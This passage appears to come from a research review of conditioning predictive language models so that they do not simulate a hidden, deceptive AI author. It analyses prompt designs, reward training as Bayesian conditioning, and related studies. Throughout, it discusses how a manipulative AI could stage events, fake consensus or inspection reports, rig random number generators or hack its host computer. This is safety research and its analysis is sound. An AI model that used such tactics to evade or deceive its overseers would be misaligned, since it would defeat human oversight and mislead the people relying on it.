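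This suggests that stating a past date in a prompt may leave much of what a model associates with the present unchanged, perhaps including the existence of AI. The evidence is narrow, though, because it comes from verb forms in three-word fragments, which are very different from a research paper. Fifty pages of consistent documents from 1950 could have a stronger effect than one sentence stating the year.

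Dates seem to matter little when models judge who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a person or an AI had written various documents, and to explain their answers, in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. In 9.5 percent of its explanations for entirely human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 argued that a date in the text placed it before language models existed. This argument could mislead the model when an AI had written up or edited a person's ideas. On those texts, Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly 80 percent of the time overall, but only 35 percent of the time when it relied on an early date.

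The team then replaced every year in 190 documents with 2026. If the models had been using the date as strong evidence against an AI author, many verdicts should have changed. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four of their 190 verdicts on prose and at most four on ideas, no more than when the team ran the same prompt again. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker open model, changed its verdict on the ideas to AI in 29 documents and to human in one, so it behaved more as the hidden-AI argument predicts. The stronger models probably found enough evidence in the text to make the date almost irrelevant. The date might have mattered more if the text had been harder to classify.

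### Recognizing an AI's prose and ideas

The same study is the best evidence that models can infer an AI author from a text. Desai and colleagues used 36,427 documents from 24 collections, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97 percent of the texts written entirely by AI, and wrongly flagged the prose of one of the 9,687 English documents written by people. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged both the prose and the ideas correctly in 27 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026.

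Desai and colleagues distinguish a text's prose, meaning its words, from its ideas, meaning what its author decided to say, such as its claims, events and organization. A hidden AI could therefore be responsible for a paper either by writing it or by giving a human author the ideas. When people had written texts in their own words from an AI's ideas, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI 98 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Opus 5.5 and 30 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. This shows that at least one current model can detect an AI's influence behind human prose, although these texts were stories, not research.

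The study used ordinary documents that people could easily have produced, so these findings don't depend on people being unable to write the text. The models used cues such as hedged assertions, which they associated with AI prose, and themes spelled out too plainly, which they associated with AI ideas. They treated precise technical detail as a sign of human ideas. A breakthrough paper is likely to contain plenty of such detail, which would count against an AI author, while the paper's improbability would count in favor of one. The study doesn't show which would have more influence, because it didn't include documents that people would be unlikely to produce.

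Models can also identify who wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 percent of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, without a list of candidates or access to the web. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. This supports the first half of the predictive picture, in which a model works backward from a text to its hidden causes. A strong model may also notice that a document is fabricated, for example if a user invents a letter from a well-known mathematician who doesn't write like that.

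The ability to identify a text's author drops sharply when the author is unfamiliar. Opus 5.5 couldn't name the writer of any of 91 stories by people it didn't know. It identified the right company for 98 percent of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but never the exact model if that model had come out in 2026. The detectors often attributed text from less familiar companies to companies they knew. The hidden AI in a prompt set centuries from now would be less familiar than any of these authors. If models have the same limits when writing as when identifying authors, a model writing as that AI might fall back on the style and ideas of the AI systems in its training data.

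Recognizing which company's AI wrote a text could matter when a user feeds one answer into the next prompt. Hubinger and colleagues worried that a model might identify the research in its prompt as AI-written, and these results make that seem likely for current models. They don't show that this would change what the model writes next, because Desai and colleagues asked for an author every time, and a model that can name an author when asked may not use that information when it continues a text.

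### How stories about AI shape the predicted AI

If a model infers a hidden AI, the danger depends on what it expects that AI to do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested where these expectations come from by training models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, mostly from the web. For some models, the team added invented documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice and behaved either well or badly.

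The team then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it faithful either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's. The documents covered only some of the scenarios, so that the team could test whether the effect spread to the others.

| Invented documents added | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered | Misaligned choices, scenarios held back |
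|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| AI systems behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The improvement from documents about well-behaved AI is large, and it extends to scenarios that none of the documents described. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data helped less, leaving 31 percent misaligned choices on the covered scenarios. The harm from documents about badly behaved AI is harder to interpret, because a model choosing at random would score 50 percent, so both 45 and 51 percent could come from models with no strong expectation either way. The increase didn't extend to the held-back scenarios. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made misaligned choices less often than the model without added documents.

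This experiment tests what a model predicts an AI would do when the prompt mentions the AI, whereas the hidden-AI argument requires the model to infer it. The models also only had to pick one of two actions, which is much easier than writing a research plan with a concealed flaw. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a hidden AI's text would always be harmful, since a model trained mostly on text about trustworthy AI might predict a trustworthy one. However, an AI that hides from its whole society is an unusual case, and stories about honest assistants may not affect what a model predicts it would do.

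### What a direct test would look like

None of these experiments tests whether a model becomes more likely to name or imitate a hidden AI as the requested work becomes less likely to come from people. Experimenters could test this by keeping the same documents from an AI-free world and varying whether the research team in them announces a routine lemma, a difficult theorem or a proof of a famous conjecture. They could then add an unfinished sentence about how the team did the work and compare the probabilities the model gives to different endings.

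On the Bayesian account, if a hidden AI were equally likely to produce any of these papers, the odds of a hidden AI over human authorship should rise a hundredfold when the chance of people writing the paper falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. As a control, the experimenters could use an equally improbable event that no AI would have a reason to arrange, such as a long run of ties in village elections. That should leave the odds unchanged.

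We know of no published experiment of this kind, though one may well exist. The comparison would be fairly easy to run on an open model, but the model's full continuations would be hard to interpret. Everything the model writes is AI text, so a detector would probably flag it whether the model was imitating a person or a machine. Fine-tuning would also complicate the results, because an assistant trained to call itself an AI might name an AI author for that reason alone.

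### Are these models predictors at all?

The hidden-AI argument assumes that a language model is a predictive model of the world, an assumption supported mainly by theory. Hubinger and colleagues think that a loose collection of heuristics, or a model that only imitates individual people, would stop improving before it reached human-level ability. They also think that training can easily produce prediction as a goal, because once a model knows a lot about the world, "predict the next token" takes very little extra information to specify, whereas "satisfy human preferences" takes a great deal. A deceptive agent with its own aims would therefore be hardly any simpler than an honest predictor, which removes one reason to expect training to produce the agent. These arguments are about what training favors, and they concede that only inspecting models' internals could show how models turn their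 knowledge into predictions.

The experimental results are mixed. A model that can identify who wrote an anonymous review has inferred a hidden cause from a text, as a predictor should. But van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating the year and choosing a verb tense rely on different internal mechanisms, and that a prompt could change one without changing the other. A predictor with a single picture of the world would use the same date for both.

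Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for outputs that score well, makes the question harder. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether prediction is the best way to understand models trained like this, but they count the training as a form of conditioning if it includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The mathematics behind this is simple. Let p₀(y) be the original probability of a text y, r(y) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The best possible result of the training is a model with

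p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If all acceptable texts earn the same reward and all others earn an enormous negative one, this is exactly the original model conditioned on the text being acceptable.

A reward can outweigh the original probabilities. Suppose text A is 1,000 times as likely as text B under the original model, but B earns 10 more points of reward. With a penalty weight of β = 5, A is still about 135 times as likely as B. With β = 1, B becomes about 22 times as likely as A. A model trained with a weak penalty may therefore write things that the original model would almost never have predicted from any writer.

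Even so, the formula gives no reason to expect the hidden AI to disappear. If a person's paper and a hidden AI's paper would earn the same reward, the reward multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio is the same as in the original model. Rewarding impressive research would favor the AI's paper only if it were more impressive than the person's, which it might be. The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may never reach, and a developer can also leave out the penalty.

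In a forum exchange about the proposal, one critic argued that it works only if the predictive picture holds extremely strongly, which the critic thought unlikely. Conditioning is supposed to let users know which condition they have imposed. But if they keep changing the prompt until the answers look better, the critic argued, they lose that knowledge, because they are selecting for whatever looks good, much as reinforcement learning does. The critic also expected that models would need to understand that they are AIs to be useful. Finally, the critic expected conditioning to get less out of a given model than ordinary training, so developers would have to wait for a larger and more dangerous model to do the same work.

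A defender of the approach accepted most of this for current models, but expected larger models to arrive anyway and wanted people to understand the dangers of predicting manipulated observations before then. The critic thought it worth investigating whether models still behave somewhat like conditioned predictors after reinforcement learning. The two were partly discussing different questions. Getting safe research from an AI-free world requires a model to follow the described conditions closely and reliably, but a hidden AI could cause harm even if the model reasons like a conditioned predictor only occasionally, on a prompt where somebody trusts the answer. Doubts about whether models behave like conditioned predictors therefore weaken the case for using such prompts more than the case for worrying about them.

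A chat assistant may still work by prediction, but of how a character would behave. Tice and colleagues treat the assistant as a persona, a character whose behavior the underlying model predicts from text about such characters in its training data. They call the range of good and bad behavior that the model draws on for this character its "alignment prior". If this is right, a user who asks an assistant for a paper from an AI-free world gets an AI character's imitation of a human author. An AI is then involved in every answer, however improbable the paper is, and the safety of the text depends largely on what sort of character the assistant is.

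The experiment offers some support for this view, since training on documents about other AI systems changed how the models behaved when the prompt cast them as AI systems. The effect also outlasted further training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model without added documents. But the further training consisted of 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. It didn't include the long reinforcement learning on difficult tasks that developers now use for their strongest models. That kind of training may change the character or leave something that is no longer much like a character.

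## Prompt designs meant to keep hidden AIs out

If a model behaves like a conditioned predictor, a user can make a hidden AI less likely by describing a world in which an advanced AI is less likely to exist, or by requesting text that people are more likely to write. Most proposed designs improve one of these probabilities but worsen the other, because the events that would keep people from building an AI are usually improbable themselves.

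### Asking only about the next few years

In the simplest design, the user asks the model for the contents of the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, five years from now. The site will probably still exist, so the request adds hardly any improbability, and five years gives people little time to build an AI. Jermyn, who proposed this in 2022, added that the user could steer the research with documents in which researchers spend more time on a neglected problem. He thinks such a mild change is unlikely to introduce a deceptive AI.

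For a breakthrough, though, a longer period can be safer than the shortest one. Suppose the predictor gives a hidden AI a 0.1 percent chance of existing today and adds 0.1 percentage points each year, and that people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a certain theorem within a year but a 1 in 20 chance within ten years. If a hidden AI would certainly supply the proof, the probability that one exists is 95 percent given a proof dated one year ahead and 18 percent given a proof dated ten years ahead. For a routine survey article, which people would write in any case, the one-year request is safer, because the probability of a hidden AI is 0.2 percent rather than 1.1 percent.

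The design is also less suitable now than when Jermyn's post appeared, because a five-year window that would have ended in 2027 runs to 2031 if it starts in late 2026. Reports of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, if they are in a predictor's training data, are good evidence that there will be AI authors in that period.

### Events that stop AI development

The user can ask about a longer period by describing an event that slows AI development. Jermyn's example is a US ban on exporting AI chip designs. Most chips designed by American companies are made abroad, so the ban would set production back by a few years while companies built new factories at home. He considers this a mild condition, given the country's long history of protectionism.

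Hubinger and colleagues add a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown of supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing power, a collapse of interest in AI, and a catastrophic solar flare. Their most drastic example is a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to work for a long time without anyone building an AI. The user could apply the survivors' solution even if the survivors never could.

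The downside of such an event depends on how improbable it is. Suppose 1,000 of a million possible worlds already contain a hidden AI, which would stage any event the prompt describes. In each of the other worlds, there is a 20 percent chance that somebody will build an AI during the requested period unless something stops them. The requested text is ordinary, so people would certainly write it if no AI did.

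| Event in the prompt | Chance of the event | Chance that somebody then builds an AI | Probability of a hidden AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 20% |
| Export ban on chip designs | 1 in 10 | 1% | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | about 0 | 50% |

The ban really happens in about 100,000 worlds, and somebody still builds an AI in about 1,000 of them. An AI stages the ban in another 1,000 worlds, so about 2 percent of the worlds that appear to have a ban contain an AI. The war stops AI development more completely, but it really happens in only about 1,000 worlds. An AI stages it in as many, so about half of the worlds that appear to have had the war contain an AI. Hubinger and colleagues consider nuclear war "not that unlikely", and if its chance were 1 in 20, that share would also be about 2 percent.

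These events also hold back human researchers. Safety researchers who test their ideas on large models need the same chips as everyone else, and the survivors of a war might have no laboratories. The design therefore suits theoretical work better than experiments.

An early disaster also gives the researchers in the described world a reason not to consult a predictive model of their own. Without such a reason, the fact that they don't use one would look suspicious. If they did use one, the predictor would have to predict itself or something like it, and Jermyn worries that it would then search for self-fulfilling predictions. A worldwide chip shortage avoids both problems and also makes every other advanced AI less likely.

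### Delay first, then a society that rejects AI

A chip shortage could explain the absence of AI for only a few years. For AI to stay absent through thousands of years of research, people would have to not want it. Jermyn imagines a religion whose followers see dignity only in the fruits of human work. If it became prominent enough, civilization might turn away from AI and toward something like the human exploration of space.

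Jermyn insists that the prompt must delay AI before it changes people's values. A coordinated change in values suggests a hidden AI, so the predictor must already consider AI extremely unlikely during the years when the religion spreads. Suppose the religion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of arising naturally over 30 years, and an AI that wanted it would certainly produce it. If there is a 10 percent chance that somebody builds such an AI in those years, then the probability that an AI produced the religion is 99 percent. If a shortage lowers that chance to 1 in 10,000, the probability falls to 9 percent.

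The order that matters is the order of events in the history the prompt describes. An ideal Bayesian predictor would give the same result if the same dated documents appeared in the prompt in a different order. The delay protects only against an AI that somebody would have built during those 30 years, because an AI that already exists could stage the shortage and then found the religion.

Jermyn suggests using the predictor to look for a plausible path, starting with very mild conditions and exploring perhaps one month at a time. A commenter doubted that a model able to predict a thousand years of history would exist before somebody built a dangerous AI. Jermyn wasn't sure, but thought a clever model could take shortcuts, so predicting twice as much history would take less than twice the computing power.

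### Leaving out the details

A user can often get the same benefit from a less specific condition. Suppose a treaty, a disaster and a collapse of investment each have a 5 percent chance of stalling AI development, and no two can happen together. A prompt that specifies the treaty can raise the odds of a hidden AI twentyfold, while one that says only that development stalled can raise them about sevenfold.

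*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* sums this up as "Specificity is your friend in planning, your enemy in execution." To estimate whether a stall is plausible, the user has to think through particular ways it could happen, but needn't put any of them in the prompt. The condition must still exclude the AI that the user wants to keep out, and a broader one, such as "AI development slowed down for a while," might not.

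In *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, Jose considers describing a predicted researcher as highly skeptical that anyone lives in a simulation, so that they wouldn't try to influence the world outside it. The prompt could also mention inspection tools running in the background that would detect a deceptive agent. Jose thinks such clauses could work, but warns that each one is another condition and may move the described world further from the ordinary one.

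Details that an AI is no more likely than people to produce, like the misprint in the earlier example, don't make a hidden AI more probable. But a user who can't tell which details a hidden AI would foresee should leave out any they don't need.

Hindsight can also help users describe a less improbable world. Lucassen and Hubinger imagine users who learn that one research program failed, that another would have succeeded, and that researchers chose between them for more or less accidental reasons. Those users could take a model trained on data from before the choice and describe a world where researchers chose the better program. That could require only a small change in events, which would be much more probable than a sudden discovery.

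### Parallel requests and serial ones

Short periods limit how much research a single request can produce. To make up for this, the user could split a problem into 100 questions, request a paper on each from the next two years, and combine the answers. Each request would be fairly probable on its own.

This works only for problems that people can divide. If each step depends on the one before, the user can put the result of one request into the next, but this compounds the improbability. Suppose the prior odds of a hidden AI are 1 to 1,000, and the user begins by asking for five years of ordinary research, which barely raises those odds. The next prompt presents that research as already finished today and asks for five more years. If people had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being five years further along than they are, the odds are now even. A third prompt presents ten years of work as finished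 today. If the chance of that is 1 in a million, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in favor of a hidden AI.

The user could instead date the first results five years ahead, when the predicted researchers would have finished them, and ask for the work that follows. The researchers would then have had time to produce the first results. But the two requests together would span ten years, during which somebody could build an AI. Lucassen and Hubinger leave open how to link requests efficiently.

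Training the model on the combined answers doesn't solve the problem either. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model would then be training on text it recognizes as AI-generated, which would make it more likely to predict AI authors in general.

Separate requests avoid the compounding, but their risks can still add up. If each run independently has a 1 percent chance of producing a hidden AI's text, the chance that at least one of 100 runs does so is

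1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The user should expect one such text per 100 runs on average.

If the predictor is certain whether a hidden AI exists, either all the runs are safe or none are. A user who thinks there is a 1 percent chance of a hidden AI then faces a 1 percent risk, however many papers they request.

Real cases could lie in between. Suppose the user thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the predictor's risk per run is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it is 9.1 percent. The average risk per run is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one AI text in 100 runs is about 19 percent.

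Hubinger and colleagues also consider comparing similar runs and taking the majority answer. If each of three independent runs has a 1 percent chance of getting its answer from a hidden AI, the chance that a hidden AI supplies at least two of the answers is about 0.03 percent. This helps only if a single bad text is harmless by itself, and it might not be if the predicted AI would try to hack the computer running the model. The method also requires answers that can be compared, which is easier to arrange for a calculation than for a research program.

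Whether further requests are worth the risk depends on how urgently the user needs the research. Lucassen and Hubinger give an example in which people will solve alignment in 35 years on average, but somebody will build a human-level AI in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two times are independent and normally distributed, the solution comes first with a probability of about 8 percent. Suppose each request saves ten years but has an independent 10 percent chance of producing a fatal text. One request raises the chance of success to 45 percent and two raise it to 75 percent. A third lowers it to 73 percent, because more time adds little by then and the request still carries a 10 percent risk.

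### A plan in two steps

Requesting a plan in parts can be worse than requesting it all at once, even when the parts are independent. In an example from *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a plan has an easy step with a 0.9 chance of success and a hard step with a 0.1 chance. The predictor's prior for a natural world (one without a manipulative AI) is 0.9, which is far more pessimistic than the 0.999 used in most of the earlier calculations.

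If the user requests a world where both steps succeeded, natural success has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and manipulation has a weight of 0.1, so the chance of a natural result is 0.081/0.181, or about 45 percent. If the user requests each step separately, the chance of a natural result is 0.81/0.91, or 89 percent, for the easy step and 0.09/0.19, or 47 percent, for the hard one. The chance that both results are natural is then 42 percent.

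| How the user carries out the plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Simulates both steps together | 45% |
| Carries out the easy step, simulates the hard one | 43% |
| Simulates each step separately | 42% |
| Carries out both steps in reality | 9% |
| Simulates the easy step, carries out the hard one | 9% |

Simulating the easy step doesn't help here, because its chance of natural success is 89 percent, compared with 90 percent for simply doing it. Simulating the hard step raises its chance from 10 to 47 percent and accounts for nearly all the benefit.

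Separate requests are better when both steps are hard. If each has a 0.1 chance, simulating them together succeeds only 8 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for separate requests. Write x₁ and x₂ for the two probabilities and n for the prior of a natural world. One request is better than two when

x₁ + x₂ > 2 − 1/n

With n = 0.9, the right side is about 0.89. Separate requests expose the user to the risk of a hidden AI twice, but the two unlikely events never have to happen in the same world.

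The comparison assumes that the user can request each step without including the other's result. If the hard step builds on the easy one, the user again has to present finished work as if it had just appeared. Even the best option, at 45 percent, leaves a 55 percent chance that a manipulative AI wrote the text.

### A trusted method as a backstop

Since no prompt is sure to exclude every AI, Hubinger and colleagues suggest also describing a world whose AIs would probably be safe. The documents could report a consensus that anyone who builds a superhuman AI should use a particular trusted method, such as whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). If the predictor still infers a hidden AI, that AI is more likely to be aligned.

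Suppose that 1,000 of a million worlds contain a malign AI now, and that people will build an AI in 100,000 others, half of them malign. The chance of a malign AI is then about 5 percent. If the consensus has a 1 in 5 chance of arising and lowers the malign share of future AIs from half to a tenth, describing it in the prompt reduces the chance of a malign AI to 1.5 percent. If the consensus has only a 1 in 500 chance of arising, describing it raises the chance of a malign AI to about 34 percent, because the AIs that already exist can fake the consensus without following it.

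The user also has to know which method to trust. Documents could report that a technique works while describing it only superficially, and a predictor that was unsure about the technique should then become more confident in it. But a predictor that is certain the technique fails will infer that the people in the documents are mistaken or that somebody is manipulating them.

One objection to relying on this design is that anyone who knows a safe way to build an AI could build that AI instead. Hubinger and colleagues reply that a prompt can describe more coordination, testing and openness than the real world is likely to have. They still think the design depends too heavily on a good idea of how to align powerful AI systems, which they don't believe anyone has. Using the design as a backstop requires less knowledge of alignment, since a method that is only somewhat safer than the alternatives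 would still help.

### Asking the predictor what to ask

Jermyn suggests asking for a note by Paul Christiano from 2027, titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago". A user who disagrees with the note might still learn where a line of research goes wrong without pursuing that research. Hubinger and colleagues apply the same idea to prompting itself by asking the predictor for research on how to condition predictors safely.

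People are more likely to make progress on designing safe prompts than to solve alignment outright, so the predictor should assign a lower probability to an AI author. Working on safe prompts now also helps, because the more progress people make, the more plausible it becomes that they will succeed in the future that the model predicts.

The user still has to trust the answer, and a hidden AI would have a strong reason to give bad advice about prompts. Such advice could do more harm than a flaw in a paper on one theorem because it could affect every later request.

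The predicted researchers might also conclude that nobody knows how to use a predictor safely for difficult work. That would be useful to learn, but it might come too late. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a careful laboratory could lose its lead over less careful competitors by building a powerful predictor, then find that it can't use it. They conclude that people need to estimate in advance how likely they are to get a useful answer.

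### Asking for less

The remaining design, which gives up some of the model's ability, is to have it imitate a known researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. Hubinger and colleagues think a long series of someone's best days could be incredibly helpful for suggesting experiments, criticizing arguments and writing code, because a researcher's best and worst days differ so much. Each good day is also ordinary, so it adds little to the probability the model assigns to a hidden AI.

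One suggested way to decide how much to ask for is to list conditions from most to least probable, measure the quality of the output for each, and stop when it no longer improves. Suppose a user tries three requests that people would fulfill with chances of 1 in 2, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. If the prior probability of a hidden AI is 0.001 and such an AI would certainly fulfill each request, then the probability of a hidden AI once the request is fulfilled is 0.2, 9 and 91 percent, respectively. If the third request produces no better research than the second, it carries a much greater risk with no benefit.

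The rule finds the limit of the model's ability, which may differ from the limit of safety. A very capable model might keep improving well past the point where people could plausibly have written the text, and some of that improvement could come from predicting an AI author. The user therefore needs a separate limit, based on what people could do. Hubinger and colleagues put the outer limit at what the most capable conceivable group of people could achieve, and expect any request beyond it to make the model predict an AI author almost automatically.

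The measurements also carry some risk, because somebody has to look at the outputs. A user who works down the list from the most probable condition at least reaches the dangerous requests last.

### Whose probabilities count

All these designs depend on the probability the predictor assigns to the prompt. The predictor may assign an event a much lower probability than the user does, as in the earlier example of a nuclear war. Even if the user is only unsure of the predictor's probability, the danger is greater than an average estimate would suggest.

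Suppose the prior for a hidden AI is 0.001, and the user thinks the predictor is equally likely to give a particular treaty a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 1,000 chance. Putting the average, about 5 percent, into the formula gives a 2 percent probability of a hidden AI. But the actual probability is either 1 percent or 50 percent, depending on which estimate the predictor uses, so the user's risk is about 25 percent.

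One way to learn the predictor's estimate of an event's probability is to sample many continuations without the condition and count how often the event happens. This works for a 1 in 10 event, but a 1 in 10,000 event takes tens of thousands of samples, which carry their own risks. Asking the model to rate the event's plausibility takes less compute, but the results of Slocum and colleagues suggest that its ratings may be unreliable.

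A user's actions can change later models' estimates of whether a hidden AI is at work. If a company starts making strange but successful decisions because a predictor recommended them, models trained on news about that company may assign a higher probability to a manipulative AI. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as using up a "weirdness commons", a shared allowance of strange events beyond which a predictor starts attributing them to an AI. They recommend taking a few reasonable-looking actions with broad effects rather than many unusual actions with narrow ones.

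### Selecting and rewarding outputs

A user can impose a very improbable condition without writing it in the prompt. If they ask for an ordinary research paper and keep asking until they get a brilliant one, that paper comes from the same distribution as if they had conditioned the predictor on a brilliant paper from the start.

Choosing the best of many outputs has a similar effect. Suppose the prompt is so mild that only 0.1 percent of outputs come from a hidden AI, but the AI's papers always look better than people's. The best of ten papers then comes from the AI 1 percent of the time, the best of 100 about 10 percent of the time, and the best of 1,000 about 63 percent of the time. If the AI's papers looked no better than people's, the chance would stay at 0.1 percent.

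Jermyn's month-by-month search for a society that rejects AI can run into this problem. If a user draws ten continuations each month and keeps the one where people grow most hostile to AI, after a year they have selected about one history in a trillion. The whole history can then be as suspicious as an outlandish prompt, even if each month looks plausible on its own.

Training with rewards also selects among outputs. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak and colleagues prove the formula given earlier for the best possible result of such training, p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The penalty for moving away from the original model is β times the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only when they are the same.

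To see why the formula holds, write p\* for the model it describes, solve for r and put the result into the training objective. For any model p,

average reward − β × KL(p, p₀) = β log Z − β × KL(p, p\*)

The term β log Z is the same for every p, so the objective is greatest when KL(p, p\*) is zero, that is, when p = p\*. This optimum has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood of the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes such training as "essentially a Bayesian inference problem". *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states, extending the result to agents that act over many steps.

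If a hidden AI's paper earns Δ more points than a person's, training multiplies the odds of a hidden AI author by exp(Δ/β). With prior odds of 1 to 999, β = 1 and a difference of 7 points, the probability of a hidden AI author rises from 0.1 to 52 percent, although the prompt hasn't changed. Without a penalty (β = 0), there is no limit on how much training can raise these odds.

Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounding rewards for this reason. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.5, training can multiply the odds by at most exp(2), or about 7.4, which keeps the probability of a hidden AI below 1 percent. They also suggest having people estimate the probability that an output has some desired property, then using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. With β = 1, the exponential cancels the logarithm, so training conditions the model on the property as people judge it.

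Even then, the user may not know what they have conditioned the model on. Training for helpfulness could condition it on a helpful AI, on an AI that pretends to be helpful, or simply on helpful text, and all three could receive the same reward. Rewarding images for their beauty could condition the model on a more beautiful world or on what a particular rater likes.

Real training also departs from the formula, which predicts that two equally rewarded answers will keep their original proportions. Models trained with rewards often settle on one kind of answer and neglect others that are just as good. The calculation is therefore more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

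The developer of a commercial chat model has already conditioned it by choosing training examples and rewarding some answers over others. Even a very mild prompt adds to these conditions, and the user doesn't know how improbable they already are.

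## Whether any prompt can rule a hidden AI out

None of these designs brings the probability of a hidden AI to zero. Hubinger and colleagues argue that no prompt can, because a user can condition only on observations, and a sufficiently capable AI could have produced any of them. If inspectors report that they found no AI, the AI may have evaded them or written the report itself, and a report from a second team would have the same problem.

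Bayes' rule turns this argument into a limit. Let A be the hypothesis that a hidden AI already exists when the described events begin, N the hypothesis that none does, and E what the prompt's documents report. The prompt multiplies the odds of A over N by the likelihood ratio, P(E | A) / P(E | N). The numerator is q, the probability that a hidden AI would bring about E, and the denominator can't exceed 1. The ratio is therefore at least q, which gives

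posterior odds ≥ q × prior odds

If q is 1, no prompt can lower the odds of a hidden AI. A prior probability of 0.001 stays at 0.001 if the described events were certain to happen without one, and rises otherwise. If q is 0.1, a prompt could at best lower the probability from 0.001 to about 0.0001.

Even without spoofing, documents can lower the odds of a hidden AI only so far. Suppose a hidden AI has a probability d of doing nothing that affects the documents, perhaps because it is waiting. If whoever built it left no trace in them either, people produce those documents as often as they would without an AI. So P(E | A) is at least d × P(E | N), and the odds can't fall below d times the prior odds. With d = 0.2, even the most convincing treaty documents could reduce the odds at most fivefold. An AI that stayed idle while people wrote the documents could still write the paper that comes after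 them.

Both limits apply to an AI that already exists. A prompt can make it much less likely that somebody builds one later. In the earlier example, the export ban on chip designs cut the overall probability of a hidden AI from 20 to 2 percent. But even a ban that was certain to happen and worked perfectly would have left the 0.1 percent probability that an AI existed from the start.

### Evidence that an AI could fake but wouldn't

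The limits leave room for observations that a hidden AI could produce but probably wouldn't. Jermyn's honeypots suggest one. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, he replaces humanity's implausible surrender with a country at war whose leaders promise their military hardware and factories to any superhuman AI that helps destroy the enemy. He wanted to see whether a simulated agent would accept. A user could instead describe a world where such an offer has stood for years and nobody has accepted it. If a hidden AI had a 90 percent chance of openly accepting, and the offer was equally likely with or without an AI, the odds of a hidden AI fall tenfold.

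This helps only against an AI that still needs an army. One that already controls the country has no use for the offer, and the subtle AI that Jermyn couldn't catch with honeypots would ignore it too. Jermyn also thought the real world already offers a hostile AI many easy opportunities, such as poorly secured military networks. If so, a predictor's estimates presumably reflect the fact that no AI has visibly seized them, and describing one more opportunity adds little.

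Hubinger and colleagues wouldn't trust a model's prediction that the world will look wonderful after somebody deploys a certain AI, because the AI could have arranged the appearances. They would probably trust a prediction that the world will be in ruins, and they suggest using such predictions to persuade developers not to deploy an AI. Evidence that no AI is present has the same weakness as the good prediction, because a hidden AI would have an incentive to produce it.

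Reports and photographs of the destruction of every computer might be the most persuasive evidence a prompt could contain against a hidden AI, because an AI needs something to run on. The actual destruction would rule out an AI whatever its motives, but the reports and photographs could be wrong, and the AI would need to save only one data center.

Observations that are hard to forge don't help much either. An AI is at least as likely as people to have factored RSA-2048, and it could have persuaded a well-known researcher to sign a document. Such evidence excludes a hidden AI only if the AI has the same limitations as a human hoaxer.

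Like the misprint in the earlier example, a random detail that nobody could foresee doesn't change the odds of a hidden AI. Suppose the user rolls dice to get 20 random digits and prints them in the prompt's newspaper as a lottery result. A hidden AI would have only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of matching them, so q becomes tiny and the first limit almost disappears. But the digits are just as unlikely in a world without an AI.

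### Leaving it to a random number generator

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a more promising use of randomness in connection with self-fulfilling predictions. If a model predicts that a stock will fall, people who read the prediction may sell and make the stock fall. To stop the model from choosing predictions for their effects, a user could describe a world where people ignore its output. But such a world is as suspicious as one where researchers never consult a predictor, and the model might again infer a deceptive AI.

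The proposed solution is for people to commit in advance to ignoring the predictor whenever a true random number generator, such as a quantum device, produces a certain number. The user then conditions on that number having come up. This commitment isn't strange for the people in the prompt if the real users have made it too, and no AI can influence a truly random number, so the improbable event doesn't make a hidden AI any more likely.

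Unfortunately, the user can supply only the observation that people used a true random number generator. The predictor might infer that an AI hacked the device or tricked everyone into thinking it was random. Let x be the chance of the number on a fair device and t the probability that a hidden AI would rig the device to produce it. The odds of a hidden AI are then multiplied by

t/x + 1 − t

With a prior probability of 0.001, this gives the following results.

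| Chance of the number (x) | Probability of a hidden AI if t = 1 in 10 | Probability of a hidden AI if t = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.11% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in a billion | over 99.9% | 50% |

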